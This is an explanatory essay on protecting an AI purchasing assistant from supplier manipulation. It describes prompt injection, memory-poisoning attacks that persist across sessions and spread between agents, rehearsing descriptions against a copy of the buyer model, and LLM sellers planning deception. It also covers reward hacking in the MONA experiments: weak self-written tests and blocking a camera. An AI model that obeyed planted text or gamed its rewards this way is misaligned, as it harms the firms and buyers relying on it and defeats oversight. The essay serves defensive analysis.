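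Several sources can make up for a missing record if they are independent. Suppose a review site is right about 60% of batches. One favourable review raises the assistant's belief from 1/3 to 0.43, which is too low to justify buying. Two independent reviews raise it to 0.53, which is enough. If the second site copied the first, the correct belief is still 0.43, and an assistant that counted both reviews as independent would cost the firm 0.07 per order on average. A supplier could exploit this by putting the same claim into several documents. Asking several agents doesn't help much if they all run on the same model and read the same page.

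In the proof, the receiver can always ignore the message. A language model reads the supplier's text alongside the firm's instructions, and if it mistakes part of that text for an instruction, the text can change its decision without changing its beliefs about the batch. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), another simulated market, therefore treats prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) as a separate tactic from persuasion and fake credentials. Telling a model to ignore something may not work. When Allouah and colleagues told their models to ignore position, the position effects hardly shrank.

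Their shoppers also had to buy one of the eight products, whereas the purchasing assistant can decline to buy. If a firm tells its assistant to fill every order, the assistant can no longer decline, and a supplier only has to look better than its rivals to make the sale.

The last condition concerns what the assistant is rewarded for. If the developer rewarded it for completed orders, it would gain from buying any batch, and the supplier wouldn't need to persuade it. Rewarding it for suitable batches is better, but still leaves out later consequences, such as storage costs or dependence on a supplier whose parts fit nobody else's machines.

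Even with the right beliefs and payoff, the assistant still has to pick the best action. When one product in the mock shop was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones on these tests. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes.

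### Rehearsing against a fixed model

A supplier with access to the assistant's model can test thousands of descriptions on it before using one. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies this advantage in theory. The sender has limited information about the receiver's beliefs and preferences, but before committing to its messages, it can ask a fixed number of questions to an oracle that simulates the receiver. The paper gives a fast algorithm for choosing the questions.

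The oracle could be a copy of the purchasing assistant. Suppose the supplier doesn't know how sure the assistant must be before it buys. If each question to the copy reveals whether the assistant would buy at one particular belief, the supplier can halve the range of possible thresholds every time, and ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Unlike a sender using Wu and colleagues' OP4, a supplier that questions a copy first loses no sales while it learns.

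Real models give noisy answers, so the supplier would have to repeat its questions. With 200 trials of one description, a purchase rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Allouah and colleagues used 200 trials to measure how often each model bought each product. They then gave the results to a seller agent, told it not to invent features, and had it rewrite one product's description once.

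| Buyer model | Average change in the product's share of purchases |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points |

The effect was statistically significant in only a quarter of the combinations of product and model, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. So a seller that knows a model's past choices can sometimes shift its later ones with wording alone. The experiment does not show that the shoppers ended up with worse products, and it leaves open what happens when a seller rewrites its text many times or when all the sellers do so.

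Rehearsal helps a sender less when the model changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the bottom row in its preview version but the top row in its official release. A firm could exploit this by choosing at random among several models for each order. That would not stop a description that works on all of them, and the sender that Cheng and You trained improved against receivers it had never practised on.

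### Does starting afresh protect the assistant?

A seller could win the trust of the shopping app that learned from its records and exploit it later. That strategy can't work on the purchasing assistant, because it won't remember that the supplier was honest last year. If the assistant is also wary, a supplier that isn't bound to a rule gains little, because the assistant buys nothing on the supplier's word, as in one-shot cheap talk. This caution also means the firm forgoes the 1/3 per order it could have gained by believing an honest supplier.

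Now suppose training has taught the assistant to believe what it reads. Clearing its memory doesn't help, because the habit is part of the model. If the supplier calls every batch suitable, the firm loses 1/3 per order on average, as the naive online buyer did, and the assistant trusts the supplier as much on the last order as on the first. Over enough orders, a low-regret learner would lose far less.

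So the assistant's exposure depends more on what it learned about its inputs in training than on whether it remembers. It seems more likely to trust them too much than too little, since developers want assistants to use retrieved documents. All of Cheng and You's receivers also moved towards the claim the sender was arguing for, though that result is only weak evidence about purchasing.

The firm could give the assistant a memory so that it learns from experience. But then the supplier may be able to influence what goes into it, whereas buyers or a platform write the record in most of the models of reputation. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, sets out how this happens. Write M_t for the memory after session t, τ_t for everything that happened in the session and x_t for its task. Then

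M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t) and c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here U is whatever procedure updates the memory, and ρ selects the stored material c_t that the agent sees at the start of session t. Since τ_t includes the text that the agent's tools returned, whoever wrote that text may influence what the agent sees in later sessions.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems and found that an instruction stored in one session could affect a later one without further action by the attacker. HERMES, which loads its memory into every session automatically, was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which reads its memory only when the agent searches it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store false memories about their users, and that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that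 shortening, summarising or ranking memories does not reliably remove planted instructions.

Contamination can also spread between agents through messages, shared memory stores and shared files, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes. In one study the survey covers, researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their dedicated memory, but some agents still passed the goals on through shared files. Starting afresh therefore protects the purchasing assistant only if the files it opens carry nothing over from earlier orders.

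These attacks plant an instruction or a false fact, which is cruder than following a signalling rule. A patient supplier might do better with true but selective notes, such as reminders of its successful deliveries, but the studies did not test this.

### Keeping the record outside the assistant

The firm can keep its own table of each supplier's claims and the inspection results, and show it to the assistant at the start of every order. The assistant then has the same information as an online buyer who sees the full record. If the supplier is patient and the two sides settle on the honest equilibrium, the firm gains up to 1/3 per order before the cost of inspection.

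A record can also carry a financial penalty. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. In one version, buyers could only rate their purchases. In the other, sellers could also back a claim with a warrant, a deposit they lost if a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false.

Sellers earned 4 from honestly selling a high-quality item and 6 from passing off a low-quality item as high-quality. The warrant on a claim of high quality required a deposit of 8, which the seller forfeited if a buyer challenged a false claim, for a net loss of 2. If buyers challenge false claims with probability q, lying under a warrant earns 6 − 8q on average, which is less than the 4 from an honest sale when q is above 1/4.

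With warrants, the number of misrepresented items sold fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, the buyers' total payoff rose from 776 to 1,485, and sellers also earned more. When the researchers questioned the sellers in the market with ratings alone, all of them showed an intention to cheat near the end of the game.

Each condition had only five runs, and the results depended heavily on the set-up. When sellers could talk to each other and faced financial pressure, misrepresented sales stayed below ten per run even with ratings alone. In a simulated price war, warrants barely changed the number of misrepresented sales (8.0 against 9.8).

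The buyers in this simulation remembered their purchases and could challenge them. The purchasing assistant stops running before the parts arrive, so the firm needs someone else to inspect them and make any challenges.

Where nobody inspects the goods, complaints may be the only evidence. Yang and colleagues design a penalty for a platform in this position. If D is the rate of complaints about a seller and r is its reputation, between 0 and 1, the seller's reputation falls each period by

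c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall severity. Complaints up to the level τ carry no penalty, which spares honest sellers whose customers complain by mistake. Without this allowance, an honest seller's reputation would settle at only 0.5 if 5% of its customers complained wrongly, each period's penalty equaled the complaint rate, and reputation regained a tenth of its shortfall every period. The factor 1 + λr raises the penalty for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less carefully. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so for the same excess of complaints, the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation is about 4.6 times the penalty for a seller with none.

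In their simulations, the penalty protected consumers partly by reducing the sales of dishonest sellers. The sellers became much more honest when a second mechanism sent them a note each time their score fell, asking them to reconsider their behavior. Explaining the reputation rule in the prompt did not make them correct themselves in the same way. The theory's patient sender would not need such a reminder. A platform may also be unable to insert one into an agent that the supplier runs.

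### Who wrote the message?

A record is of little use if the supplier can escape it by changing its name. In the market with only ratings, Lei and colleagues found signs in 63% of cases that sellers planned to return under a new identity. Provenance checks, which establish where a message came from, make it harder to switch identities.

Signatures don't establish that a message is true. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between AI agents, notes that current systems often rely on cryptographic signatures or credentials tied to an account, which carry no information about an agent's capabilities, authorisation or policies. For the purchasing assistant, a signature is mainly useful for matching a description to the supplier's record and for spotting when supposedly independent pages share an author.

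*Zombie Agents* recommends similar precautions for memory, such as labeling each entry with its origin, keeping untrusted text apart from instructions, and checking any action that stored material has influenced. In purchasing, strict checks could also shut out honest suppliers that have no history yet.

### Far-sighted approval of single orders

Better information doesn't supply what the assistant's payoff leaves out, but a far-sighted overseer could, by judging each order in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method of this kind, though its aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI system combines steps in a way its designers would not want, to earn a high reward that no single step could achieve.

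In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system chooses its action for the sake of present and future rewards. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a system in situation s chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so training gives the system no incentive to prepare for them in ways that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues caution that this removes the incentive only, and that a model may still pursue longer schemes for other reasons.

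The overseer's estimate would work for the purchasing assistant like the storage charge on the employee's budget. If buying a batch ties the firm more closely to the supplier and so costs it 0.5 later, the overseer subtracts 0.5 from the reward for buying. The assistant then buys only at a belief of 0.75 or more, so a committed supplier has to lie less.

The method worked well in small experiments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests so simple that bad programs could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a grid game, a system could cheat by blocking a camera and then scoring twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that ordinary training produced this cheating 91.5% of the time and MONA never did.

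These are all hacks by the system itself. Farquhar and colleagues did not test what happens when an outsider feeds the system misleading information, and they stress that MONA cannot prevent one-step hacks. Believing one false description is also a one-step mistake, so the purchasing assistant would still need protection against it.

One of their experiments bears on persuasion. A model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the right decision in the artificial data. The decision then depended only on the rewritten text. When approval of the rewrites was based on the results of a frozen model's decisions, the first model learned to vary the tone of its summaries with nationality, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. The first model was in effect a sender that had trained against a fixed receiver and found wording that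 influenced it. The two models had no conflict of interest here, but a sender with other aims could train in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. If the purchasing assistant's overseer knows only what the supplier wrote, the supplier can try to persuade the overseer as well as the assistant. The overseer therefore needs the inspection record from earlier orders, but should judge the present order before its results come in.

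Approval also takes up the overseer's time, and it may reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. To save the overseer's time, Heath trained a simple model to give the approval. In his best run, the system never cheated in the camera game, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The low success rate may partly explain the lack of cheating, because a system that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. Heath also ran most configurations only once, for at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

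The protections compare as follows.

| Protection | Condition it repairs | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of claims and outcomes | Knowledge of the lying rate; a correct prior | Inspections; wrongful complaints against honest suppliers | Fewer misrepresented sales with warrants in simulations by Lei and colleagues |
| Several sources | Independent evidence | Time and fees; hidden copying between sources | Theory only, for this case |
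| Provenance checks | Knowledge of who is speaking; a record that suppliers cannot shed | Barriers to new suppliers | Recommended by *Zombie Agents* for memory, with tests left to future work |
| Far-sighted approval | A payoff that covers later costs | The overseer's time; lower performance | Prevents a system's own multi-step hacks in tests by Farquhar and colleagues |

None of these fully restores the freedom to ignore a message. To restore it fully, the firm would have to keep the supplier's text from reaching the part of the system that makes the decision, for example by passing on only a few standard fields. Doing so would lose useful detail.

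Unlike a series of independent human buyers, the firm can also bind its assistant to a rule that is not always best for the current order, such as a quota or a boycott of any supplier that has lied. If the firm bought exactly 100 of every 300 batches, choosing those the supplier recommended most strongly, lying would not raise the supplier's total sales. Even a small cost of handling returns could then lead a patient supplier to recommend the suitable batches first, as long as about a third of all batches are suitable.
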